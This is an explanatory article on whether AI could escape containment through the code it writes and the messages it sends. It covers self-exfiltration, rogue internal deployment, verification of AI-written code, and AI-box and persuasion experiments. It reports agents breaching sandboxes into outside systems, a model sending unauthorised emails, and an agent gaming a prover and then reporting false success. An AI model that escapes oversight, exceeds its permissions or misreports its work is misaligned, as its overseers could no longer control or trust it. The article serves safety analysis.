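# Could an AI Escape Confinement Through the Software It Writes and the Messages It Sends?

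## What counts as an escape, and what is indirect control?

AI containment is the use of technical and human measures to keep an artificial intelligence within set limits, such as which computers it can reach, which files it can read, or whom it can write to. Developers contain an AI while they test it, and firms that later put it to work usually contain it too. Writers on the subject have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether containment could hold against a very capable AI, and real incidents in 2026 gave them firmer evidence to argue over. A difficulty in nearly every version of the argument is that people confine an AI but also want work from it, and that work has to leave confinement to be useful.

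Suppose a small firm that rents out holiday cottages uses an AI to maintain its booking software and answer its customers. The AI has no open internet access. It can change a copy of the program's code, run tests on one isolated machine, and write replies for the firm's mail system to send. On Monday it rewrites the rule for late cancellations. An engineer reviews the change and installs it, and the firm's server then issues refunds under the new rule, using payment accounts that the AI cannot access. On Tuesday the AI writes to tell a family that the keys are with a neighbour, and the family drives four hours because of that message.

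Nothing has escaped in any everyday sense, since the AI stayed on its one machine and did its job. But money moved and a family got into a car because of what it wrote. *Indirect control* is the influence an AI has because others run its code or act on its messages. An AI can have this influence without intending to, since a mistake in the refund rule moves money just as a deliberate change would. The firm is paying for this influence, so it is not a defect in the arrangement.

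Some companies already rely on such work far more heavily than the cottage firm does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In February 2026, NDTV reported that, according to Anthropic, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to finish a task.

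### What the sandbox holds

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of such a system. It takes in text and produces more text. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The cottage firm probably has neither. Its AI's weights are stored on servers the developer controls, and the firm pays to send text there and get text back.

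An *agent* is a model that someone has connected to tools, such as a command line, a browser or email, and set to carry out a task over many steps. A *sandbox* is a computer environment built to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described a sandbox that gave each agent a usable computer, with separate controls on what that computer could reach over the network.

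An *output channel* is any path by which what the AI produces reaches people or machines outside the sandbox. The cottage firm opened two on purpose, one for code and one for letters. Other channels exist by accident. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) requires a container to block every unintended channel, inward or outward, including internet connections and data left over from one test to the next. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The paper also distinguishes the container from the policy. Software can enforce a rule about whom the AI may communicate with, but developers have to decide what the rule is. Containment therefore includes the engineer who approves the cancellation rule as well as the isolated machine. That engineer is a *gatekeeper*, a person who must consent before the AI, or something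 it made, can go outside the sandbox.

The model behind an AI agent usually runs outside the sandbox, so the word "escape", which suggests leaving a cage, does not fit its situation. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three jobs that "will almost surely be hosted on logically different computers". One computer holds the model and produces its text. Another runs the agent's loop, which sends the model a request, reads the reply, and passes any command in the reply to the right tool. A third runs the agent's commands and produces results. The sandbox surrounds only this third computer.

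This layout is typical of agents that a company runs as an online service. When someone runs an agent on a laptop, the loop and the commands may run on the same machine. If the developer has published the model's weights, they may be on the laptop too, but there is little reason to guard weights that anyone can download.

### Four things that people call escape

News reports and forum arguments use "escape" for at least four different events, which differ in where the model runs and who can stop it.

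| Term | What happens | Where the weights are | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised outside access | An agent reaches systems beyond its sandbox | Where they were before | The developer, by stopping the model |
| Self-exfiltration | A model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control | In both places | For the copy, whoever controls the other computers |
| Rogue internal deployment | A model runs on its developer's own computers without the developer's supervision | Still with the developer | The developer, once somebody notices |
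| Autonomous replication | A model keeps itself running and makes copies without human help | Wherever a copy runs | The owner of each computer, one at a time |

Unauthorised outside access requires a gap in the controls around a sandbox and enough skill to use it. In a prominent case from July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Agents in the test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The agents did not need to possess the model's weights, because they acted through remote commands while the model that wrote the commands ran elsewhere.

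A forum post from that summer, *But have the weights left the server*, demanded that OpenAI show that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer. Several people replied that a copy was unlikely, because the weights are kept on separate machines from the tests. They added that developers guard those machines more closely, since a competitor could use the weights. One commenter knew of no disclosure, or even suggestion, that weights had gone. The poster did not dispute the odds, but held that a developer should have to produce evidence after every such incident. That seems right, because although the separation of machines means that outside access does not amount to self-exfiltration, developers have to build that separation and can build it badly. The July agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's. Another reply raised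 a mixed case that a check on the weights alone would miss, in which the program that runs the agent's loop moves elsewhere while the model keeps answering from its developer's servers.

Self-exfiltration requires more, because the model has to reach the machines that hold its weights, move a very large amount of data out, and have somewhere to put it. In its April 2026 risk update on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that doing this unnoticed would take considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems, and that the first steps would look highly suspicious. The copied weights would also do nothing until someone or something set up computers to run them and paid to keep them running. Anthropic still counted the copying as a harm even if the model then failed to operate independently, because a thief could take the weights from a server with weaker protection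 than Anthropic's own.

The company rated the stakes of this pathway as low compared with most of the others it examined. It said the benefit of catching a model in the attempt would arguably outweigh the damage from a successful one. This is a developer's judgement about its own product, based on the limits of one model in spring 2026. The company warns in the same document that its conclusions do not automatically apply to later models.

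In a rogue internal deployment, the model stays on its developer's systems. Redwood Research's June 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* discussed this case alongside the external one, in which the model ends up on hardware its developer does not control, and called the internal version underrated. It is easy to overlook because checks for a model leaving the company's systems would not detect it. Anthropic describes the persistent form as an instance with reduced safeguards that runs unmonitored on company systems for more than a few days. The model would have to remove the safeguards, obtain computing power, and do meaningful work without being detected. Computing power is expensive enough that many employees have reason to notice when some of it goes missing. Anthropic found no goals in Mythos Preview that would drive it to seek power in this way, but thought it at least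 somewhat plausible that the model might launch such an instance as a shortcut, for instance to get around a limit on how fast it could work.

Autonomous replication is the most demanding over time because, after making a first copy, the model must keep paying for or stealing computers, recover when someone shuts a copy down, and repeat the process. Anthropic judged sustained, undetected self-sufficiency to be near or beyond the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. Replication can happen without self-exfiltration if a developer has published the weights or a human thief has taken them, since the model then doesn't need to copy them out of a guarded system.

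None of these events implies the others. If the cottage firm's AI found a way from its test machine into the firm's accounts, that would be unauthorised outside access and a serious matter for the firm. But the AI's weights would still be in the developer's data centre, which is not part of the firm's network.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale for loss of control rates severity by spread, concealment and harm, so a high level need not mean that any model weights have moved. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the institute, placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. Level 3, as set out in the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, requires several incidents in everyday use with a consistent pattern. Level 5 means that the mechanisms of control have failed fundamentally and corrections no longer work. The institute therefore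 rated agents that had taken unauthorised actions against real systems as still some way short of a general loss of control.

Indirect control is a condition of ordinary work, not an event, so it belongs in neither the table nor the scale. It can lead to any of the four or to none. The same kind of work can give an AI's code access to very different systems, depending on where the AI is employed. When the cottage firm's server runs the AI's code, the code acts with the server's permissions, which cover bookings and refunds. When a developer employs its own model as a programmer, some of the model's code may run close to the systems that store and supervise the model.

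### An older argument about confinement

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could safely use superhuman machines by holding them behind rules or physical barriers and examining their results. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

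In this story the prisoner gets out because the masters take the advice, not by breaking a lock, so it is an argument about indirect control. The argument is incomplete because Vinge did not explain why the masters would act on advice they had not checked. Speed gives the prisoner longer to prepare, but it does not force the masters to act, and slow masters could simply take their time.

Vinge also distrusted Drexler's other barrier, rules. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would leave it clearly less able than a mind without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous version. This objection has held up better than the house example because it applies even to AIs that aren't superhuman, as long as one firm restricts its AI more than a competitor does.

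In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered building AI inside a simulated world from which no information could leak, so that people could study it before giving it access to the real world. He concluded that a perfect seal is either impossible or pointless, because an AI that is of any use or interest must have some effect on people, and merely watching it lets information out. The seal would also have to keep information about the real world from reaching the AI. An AI with human texts to read could model its observers and work out what would lead them to release it, a possibility that people have explored in a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. But an AI sealed off in both directions could not do practical work such as maintaining a booking system.

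Chalmers expected that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond any human mind, would almost certainly escape if it aimed to. He thought imperfect confinement was still well worth having for earlier, weaker systems, because it would at least give people time to observe them. The dispute between Vinge and Drexler had left little room for this middle position, which concerns systems like the present ones.

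In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the remedies into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what an AI can do, and includes sandboxes and oracles, which are AIs restricted to answering questions. Motivation selection shapes what an AI wants, so that it would not escape even if it found a way. Bostrom recommended capability control only as a supplement to motivation selection.

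The distinction matters for code and letters. Limits on reach can stop the cottage firm's AI from connecting to a bank, but they do much less to control what it writes in a letter it is allowed to send. To guard against a bad letter, the firm depends on someone reading it critically or on the AI having no aim that such a letter would serve. Developers now work on both the limits and the aims. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control over weights, and stricter requirements on alignment, the fit between a model's aims and those its developer intended. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. That is a forecast, but it agrees with Bostrom's ranking.

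### What a closed channel costs

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they hinder an AI's development and use. A light measure is about as much trouble for a developer as adopting a software library. A medium one noticeably reduces performance or ease of development, and a heavy one severely hinders the AI's development or use. Their example of a heavy measure is to let an AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They accepted that this would keep the AI from talking its way out, but it would also make the AI far less useful and much harder to study. In 2016 they thought light measures were enough for the research of the time and the only ones developers were likely to adopt, but they did not expect them to suffice for systems that could improve themselves.

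The same trade-off appears ten years later in OpenAI's account of its test environment. Some tasks needed web browsing or additional software, so the environment provided controlled access to both, with rules whose strictness varied by task. OpenAI wrote that the controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. The July agents got out through access that the work required.

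The cottage firm could close its channels. If employees wrote the letters, no family would set off on the AI's word, but the firm would again have to pay people to answer its mail. If the AI could only describe its code changes and a programmer had to write them, a human would again be responsible for refunds, but the firm would have to pay the programmer. Any channel the firm leaves open so that the AI can do its work is also a possible route out. How much the AI could do through that channel depends on the permissions its code runs with and on what the person who opens its letter is able and willing to do.

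## Does writing software give an AI a way out?

Computer scientists worked on a version of this question long before AI could write programs. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer wants the program's results but does not want the program to pass the data to its owner. Lampson called the task of running a program under such a restriction the confinement problem.

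The simplest rule would be total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as "quite impractical", because programs depend on the operating system for basic services, and even requests that look harmless can leak information to it. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the operating system, because it can't be confined. Lampson argued that people could write a trustworthy one, but only with difficulty, because they would have to find and block every path by which information might leak. He doubted that any rigorous method would find all these paths in a system of even moderate complexity.

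Lampson was writing about calls that a program makes while it runs. The cottage firm's AI never calls the booking server, but an engineer copies its new cancellation rule there, and the server may run the rule for years. Lampson's reasoning still applies because he treated confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. The cancellation rule ran in confinement on the test machine, but the same code can issue refunds when it runs on the server. To limit the AI's influence, the firm has to confine the code wherever it runs or have good grounds for trusting it.

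Confining the code means applying *least privilege*, the principle of giving a program only the access its current task needs. The server could let the cancellation rule refund a booking up to the amount the guest paid, but give it no access to the network or to other guests' records. Babcock and colleagues recommended this principle for AI containment, which they saw as a special case of running untrusted code. They also warned that an AI inside several layers of containment doesn't have to break through them one by one if an output gives it control at a higher level. They therefore considered such outputs more critical to defend against. Code that an engineer installs can be an output of this kind. In at least one real case, outside machines ran a software package that an AI agent had published.

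Least privilege doesn't limit the access a task needs. A refund rule must be able to issue refunds, so somebody has to judge whether it issues the right ones. Lampson noted that a program could injure its customer by leaking data or by failing to "perform as advertised", and he knew of no general technical solution to the second problem "short of program certification". He added that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves none. If a refund rule pays out too much, the firm's accounts will show it, but they might not show that a piece of code had given an AI access to another machine.

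Some writers think that a sufficiently capable AI cannot be trusted. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, treats a fully sealed AI as useless, as Chalmers did, and compares verifying a superintelligence's invention to examining an alien machine whose makers had reason to trick the people examining it. This argument depends on nobody being able to check the work, which may be true of an invention beyond human understanding but is not true of a cancellation rule that an engineer can read in a few minutes.

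### Why reading the code is not enough

The engineer reads *source code*, the text that programmers write. In many languages, a program called a *compiler* translates the source code into the machine instructions that the computer runs, and hardly anyone looks at those instructions. An engineer who approves the source code is therefore also trusting the compiler.

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a compiler he altered to show that a program could contain a hidden flaw with no trace of it in any source code. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. He said he could have used any tool that handles other programs for the demonstration, and that the closer a flaw lies to the hardware, the harder it is to detect. He also suggested, at a time when people wrote all software,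 that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it.

AI can now write compilers too. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic produced with a team of AI agents in two weeks for less than $20,000. It could build large, widely used programs. Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so he has an interest in how the title's question is answered. But his example bears directly on Thompson's point, because if an AI writes both a program and the compiler that builds it, a careful reading of the program leaves the compiler unexamined.

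For two decades Thompson's problem seemed to have no good remedy. Wheeler proposed one in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. A defender uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect compiler from its source, then checks whether the result matches the version in use bit for bit. If it does, the source accurately describes what that version does. Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions and tested the method on four compilers, including one he had deliberately corrupted and one very widely used in industry. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose, even one chosen after the attack.

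A compiler that passes the check can still be harmful. Wheeler says the check only lets people read the source instead of the machine instructions, and the source may still contain something unwelcome. The method also needs independent tools, and ensuring their independence takes more care when one model may have written several of them. Hardware is harder to check because two chips are much more difficult to compare than two files. Within those limits, Wheeler reduced a problem that had looked hopeless to ordinary code review, and Thompson's conclusion now applies to people who have not made the comparison.

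### Why no procedure can judge every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no machine could review software and correctly determine, for every program, whether it would do harm. The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the task of deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this. In outline, if there were one, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

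Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem, in these steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure *Harm(R, D)* always gives the right answer to the question whether program *R*, run on input *D*, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if that run ever finishes, does something harmful.
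3. *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it does not.
4. Applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would therefore reveal whether *T* halts on *I*, for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

They then assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. On that assumption, no single algorithm can contain the machine in every case.

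The proof is sound, but it shows less than press reports at the time suggested. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the argument to a theorem about all programs, not just AI, that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem rules out a general method for predicting what every program will do, but individual programs can still be predictable, such as one that prints a sentence and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers can write particular programs in ways that make them easier to check, and they could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. CSER also cautioned that a program whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still be too complex for anyone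 to predict in practice.

Another reply, which matters more for code that an AI hands over, is that safety requires only refusing every harmful program, whereas a perfect harm-checker must also accept every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a checker that refuses all harmful programs and some harmless ones too. Refusing everything would be safe but useless. A more useful policy is to accept a program only if it comes with a proof that it has some stated property, and a simple checker confirms the proof. The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from the steps before, not work out what an arbitrary program will do.

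Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, the field that produces such proofs, but dismissed it, arguing that its techniques work only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the whole state of the world. This is a reasonable objection to verifying the superintelligence itself. But a cancellation rule is a restricted program with a handful of inputs, even if a superintelligence wrote it. They also conceded that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero.

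### Making proof a condition of acceptance

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula developed *proof-carrying code*, software that carries its own proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made it the basis of a plan for controlling AI. In their scheme, an AI may write the code and the proof, but never the proof-checker. People need to understand only the *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do, and the checker, which can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker that can check proofs across mainstream mathematics. The AI's intentions don't matter, because a false theorem has no valid proof, however clever the AI is.

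Tegmark and Omohundro make the larger claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. They argue that if a safety property has no proof, then some way of violating it must exist, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a violation can exist but be too hard for any AI to find, and a proof can exist but be too long for anyone to write down. Proofs and violations also concern a mathematical model of the computer, which the real machine may not match. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that nobody knows how to specify "do not harm humans". They propose starting with properties that are easier to write down, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

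That example is close to what containment requires. Proving that code touches only certain files and contacts only certain machines would do much to stop it from serving as a way out, and a developer would not have to prove it harmless in every respect. For the cottage firm, a proof might establish that no refund exceeds what the guest paid and that every refund goes back to the card used for the payment. The proof would hold for every possible booking, whereas a test covers only the bookings somebody thought to try.

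By 2026 AI had made such proofs much easier to produce. De Moura describes an experiment by his colleague Kim Morrison in which Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude had little human guidance and no special training for proofs. The new version passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte returns exactly the original. A program that did not shrink the data could satisfy the same theorem, so even a complete proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. Companies also use Lean for security software. Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, which decides who can access what, and Microsoft is verifying a cryptographic library.

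The most detailed account of costs comes from a German security company. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 write encryption and secure-messaging software in a language made for verification. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the work but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. The automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate claims about a collection of nearly 78,000 lines. Three of the projects together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in fees. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand, but the estimate rests on a single comparison with a junior developer. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a case study by people describing their own project, goes further and calls machine verification "essential to productivity"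 at the speed AI writes.

For a few of the components in Philipp's work, the prover showed that the code computes what its specification requires. For all the communication protocols and the newer encryption schemes, it showed only that the code would not fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading memory it should not. This is useful because attackers often exploit such failures, but code without them can still do the wrong thing.

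### What proofs have missed

For example, one of Philipp's agents was writing a program for secure remote connections and put two items in the wrong order when deriving an encryption key. Every proof passed, and the program appeared to connect successfully. The fault showed only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with an independent program and the message came out as nonsense. Nobody had specified the order of the items, so no proof covered it. In another component, the agent wrote code that was right for the smallest of several settings but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof passed again, but the published test values for the larger settings revealed the mistake.

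Other gaps lie outside the specification. A program can give correct answers and still reveal a secret through the time it takes to compute them, so Philipp measured timing separately. The proofs also cover only the source code, which an ordinary, unverified compiler then translated. Thompson's problem therefore still applies to the proven code, though Wheeler's comparison can help.

An agent can also change what it has to prove. Philipp saw an agent get past the prover by making it assume unproved claims, and then report success. This is *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A human reviewer caught it, but after Philipp forbade that shortcut, the agent found another way to leave code unproved. De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true of a finished proof of a fixed statement, but the agent in Philipp's project had some control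 over which statements the prover required it to prove, and used it. A firm that requires proof before accepting an AI's code would therefore have to prevent the AI from changing the specification, the checker or the checker's settings.

If an AI could write the specification too, people would only have to agree to it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from public software projects, each with a correct formal specification built in advance. Giving the model these specifications raised its success rate from 85% to 95%, but when it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, which was carried out by language models. The usual fault was that a specification covered only part of the required behaviour.

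Their proofs covered only the new or changed code, because proving everything that a large program does would be infeasible. They made assumptions about the existing functions this code relied on, and they tested those assumptions with many inputs but did not prove them. Similarly, a proof about the cottage firm's cancellation rule would depend on what the payment system does with the rule's instructions, and the firm probably has no proof about the payment system.

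De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means, a question that better tools would not settle. A written specification makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to make it. If guests who cancel because of a death in the family should get refunds, the firm has to specify that rule before anyone can prove that the software follows it.

### How much AI-written code do people read?

The share of code written by AI has grown quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share when it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%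 in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The same article cites a survey that used a looser measure and covered an earlier year, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

Both companies say that people still decide what code goes into their software. Google's engineers approve the generated code. At Anthropic, engineers choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). But engineers can approve a change without reading every line, and neither company's percentage measures how much of the code they read. Anthropic says its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according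 to The Decoder. Reading all of it would give each engineer about eight times as much to read, so it seems more likely that they read some of it less closely or leave part of the checking to machines.

At least one company, StrongDM, has adopted a process in which no human writes or reviews code. Its AI team described the process in February 2026, as Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* recounts. People write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores.

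### Are review and testing enough?

A sceptic can answer that most software has never been proved correct, and the world gets along well enough. De Moura himself grants that most critical software works, thanks to testing, code review and experience. Philipp's results also give the sceptic some support, since ordinary tests found the worst faults that the proofs had missed. In a report quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic rated Claude's code as somewhat worse than its own staff's in late 2025 and "roughly at parity" by mid-2026. On this view, an AI is another programmer, and software companies already have procedures for catching programmers' mistakes.

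Those procedures miss many flaws. Heartbleed, a human-written flaw in a widely used security library, survived two years of code review. Ma and colleagues found that about a quarter of the AI-written fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. This shows how little a passed test can mean, though the figure doesn't apply to software in use, because companies run more tests than a benchmark does and have people review the results. If one model writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same wrong assumption, and the tests won't catch the resulting error.

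The comparison with a human programmer is weakest where a flaw might be deliberate, because the finding that AI code matches human code in quality applies to code written in good faith. De Moura argues that traditional review cannot reliably detect vulnerabilities made subtle on purpose, and that an adversary who knows the tests can plant faults that pass them. An AI that wanted to escape and wrote code for its own developer would be such an adversary, and its code might also run close to the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if they could fully build their own successors.

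How much checking is enough therefore depends on what the code can reach. For the cottage firm, an engineer's review, some tests and a cap on refunds are probably sufficient, because a bad refund shows up in the accounts and the firm can recover from it. The sceptic is right about most software of this kind. The case for proof is much stronger for the comparatively small amount of code that confines the AI, such as sandboxes, access controls and the tools that build other programs. Every restriction on the AI depends on this code, and a fault in it may leave no evidence. Some of it is also easier to specify than most software, as Tegmark and Omohundro's example of valid credentials suggests. People have already written the core of at least one operating system, seL4, and formal proofs of its properties by hand, though Lampson had said this sort of program would be hard to make trustworthy.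 But StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can get into a company's systems, has given up human review and relies on test scenarios.

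## Does corresponding with people give an AI a way out?

Code runs with whatever permissions its server has, but a letter has no effect until somebody acts on it. When the cottage firm's AI wrote that the keys were with a neighbour, the family acted on the message by driving for four hours. To escape by letter, an AI would need a reader who can give it more access and who breaks the rules to do so. Vinge's story of the locked house doesn't explain why such a reader would comply. A role-playing game from 2002 was an early attempt to supply that explanation, and large experiments on persuasion have followed.

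### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued with people who wanted to keep a superhuman AI confined and talk to it until they were sure it was safe. Some said they could not imagine anything it could say that would make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, and to pay the other player if he failed to talk his way out. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20.

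After the second game he wrote down a set of rules. The person playing the AI may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it does not count. The gatekeeper alone decides, and may not consult real friends or demand that the AI convince a committee. If the gatekeeper wants to test something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI's player says how the test turned out. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

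In a July 2002 message, Yudkowsky explained that the game was meant to show that people who could not imagine giving in were wrong. A single release is enough to show this, but the game cannot measure how often a gatekeeper would give in.

The AI-boxing page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, counts five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and reports that both players got out many times but not every time. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had won his first three games and lost the last two. Tuxedage repeated the experiment and reported two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, then rewrote the rules after finding them inadequate. Another player describes giving in to the AI in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

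Because Yudkowsky's transcripts are secret, nobody else can check why his gatekeepers gave in, or whether what persuaded them depended on the game or would also have worked on an engineer with a real AI. He kept the transcripts secret because anyone who read a winning one could decide that it would not have worked on them, which is a fair point about hindsight. The procedure also varied. Yudkowsky's opponents approached him, while Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

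The role-play distorts the result in both directions. A human played the AI, so a superhuman one might do better. But the gatekeepers were not risking their jobs or anybody's safety, could not independently test what the AI told them, and decided alone. In a forum thread called *The AI Box Experiment*, one commenter passed on a colleague's counterexample that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. A prison has a system of checks on its guards, with penalties for disloyal ones, and getting past such a system can be much harder than convincing one person. Yudkowsky left such systems out on purpose, though he suggested a committee of gatekeepers as a later variant. He also remarked that where security was lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a phone. On that view, the number of people who can let an AI out matters as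 much as how hard each of them is to persuade.

One rule makes the game harder for the AI than real work would be. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint, or grants a limited internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI has not won. This rule limited the game to the disputed question of whether a person could resist a direct appeal for release. At the cottage firm, though, the AI never has to ask for release, because the engineer routinely installs its code.

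### How persuasive is AI when researchers measure it?

Researchers have since measured persuasion with control groups and published methods, though on political opinions, not gatekeepers. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly paired 900 people with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a social or political question, such as whether students should wear uniforms. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received a few facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds that a participant would move towards the opponent's side by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who did not have them, with a wide uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. Setting ties aside,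 an 81% rise in odds means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time, not that 81% more people changed their minds.

Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did not do measurably better than a person. The paper concluded that the facts gave the model an extra advantage, but an *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. In the corrected comparison, the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them could be due to chance.

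Larger experiments suggest that personal details matter little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model, so an AI that can exchange messages with people has an advantage over one that can only send them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

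Skilled persuaders are a harder test for an AI than ordinary volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI, it still moved opinion further than they did, but by a smaller margin.

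The gap did close when the AI had to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI normally produced nearly 300 words in under a second. Speed gave Vinge's prisoner more time to think, but in these experiments the advantage seems to come from how much material the reader receives in a few minutes. Readers were also poor at judging that material. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. This is a bad sign for gatekeepers, whose job is mostly to check what they read.

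When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a gatekeeper might only have to give in once, and the release would not be undone if the AI's influence later faded.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

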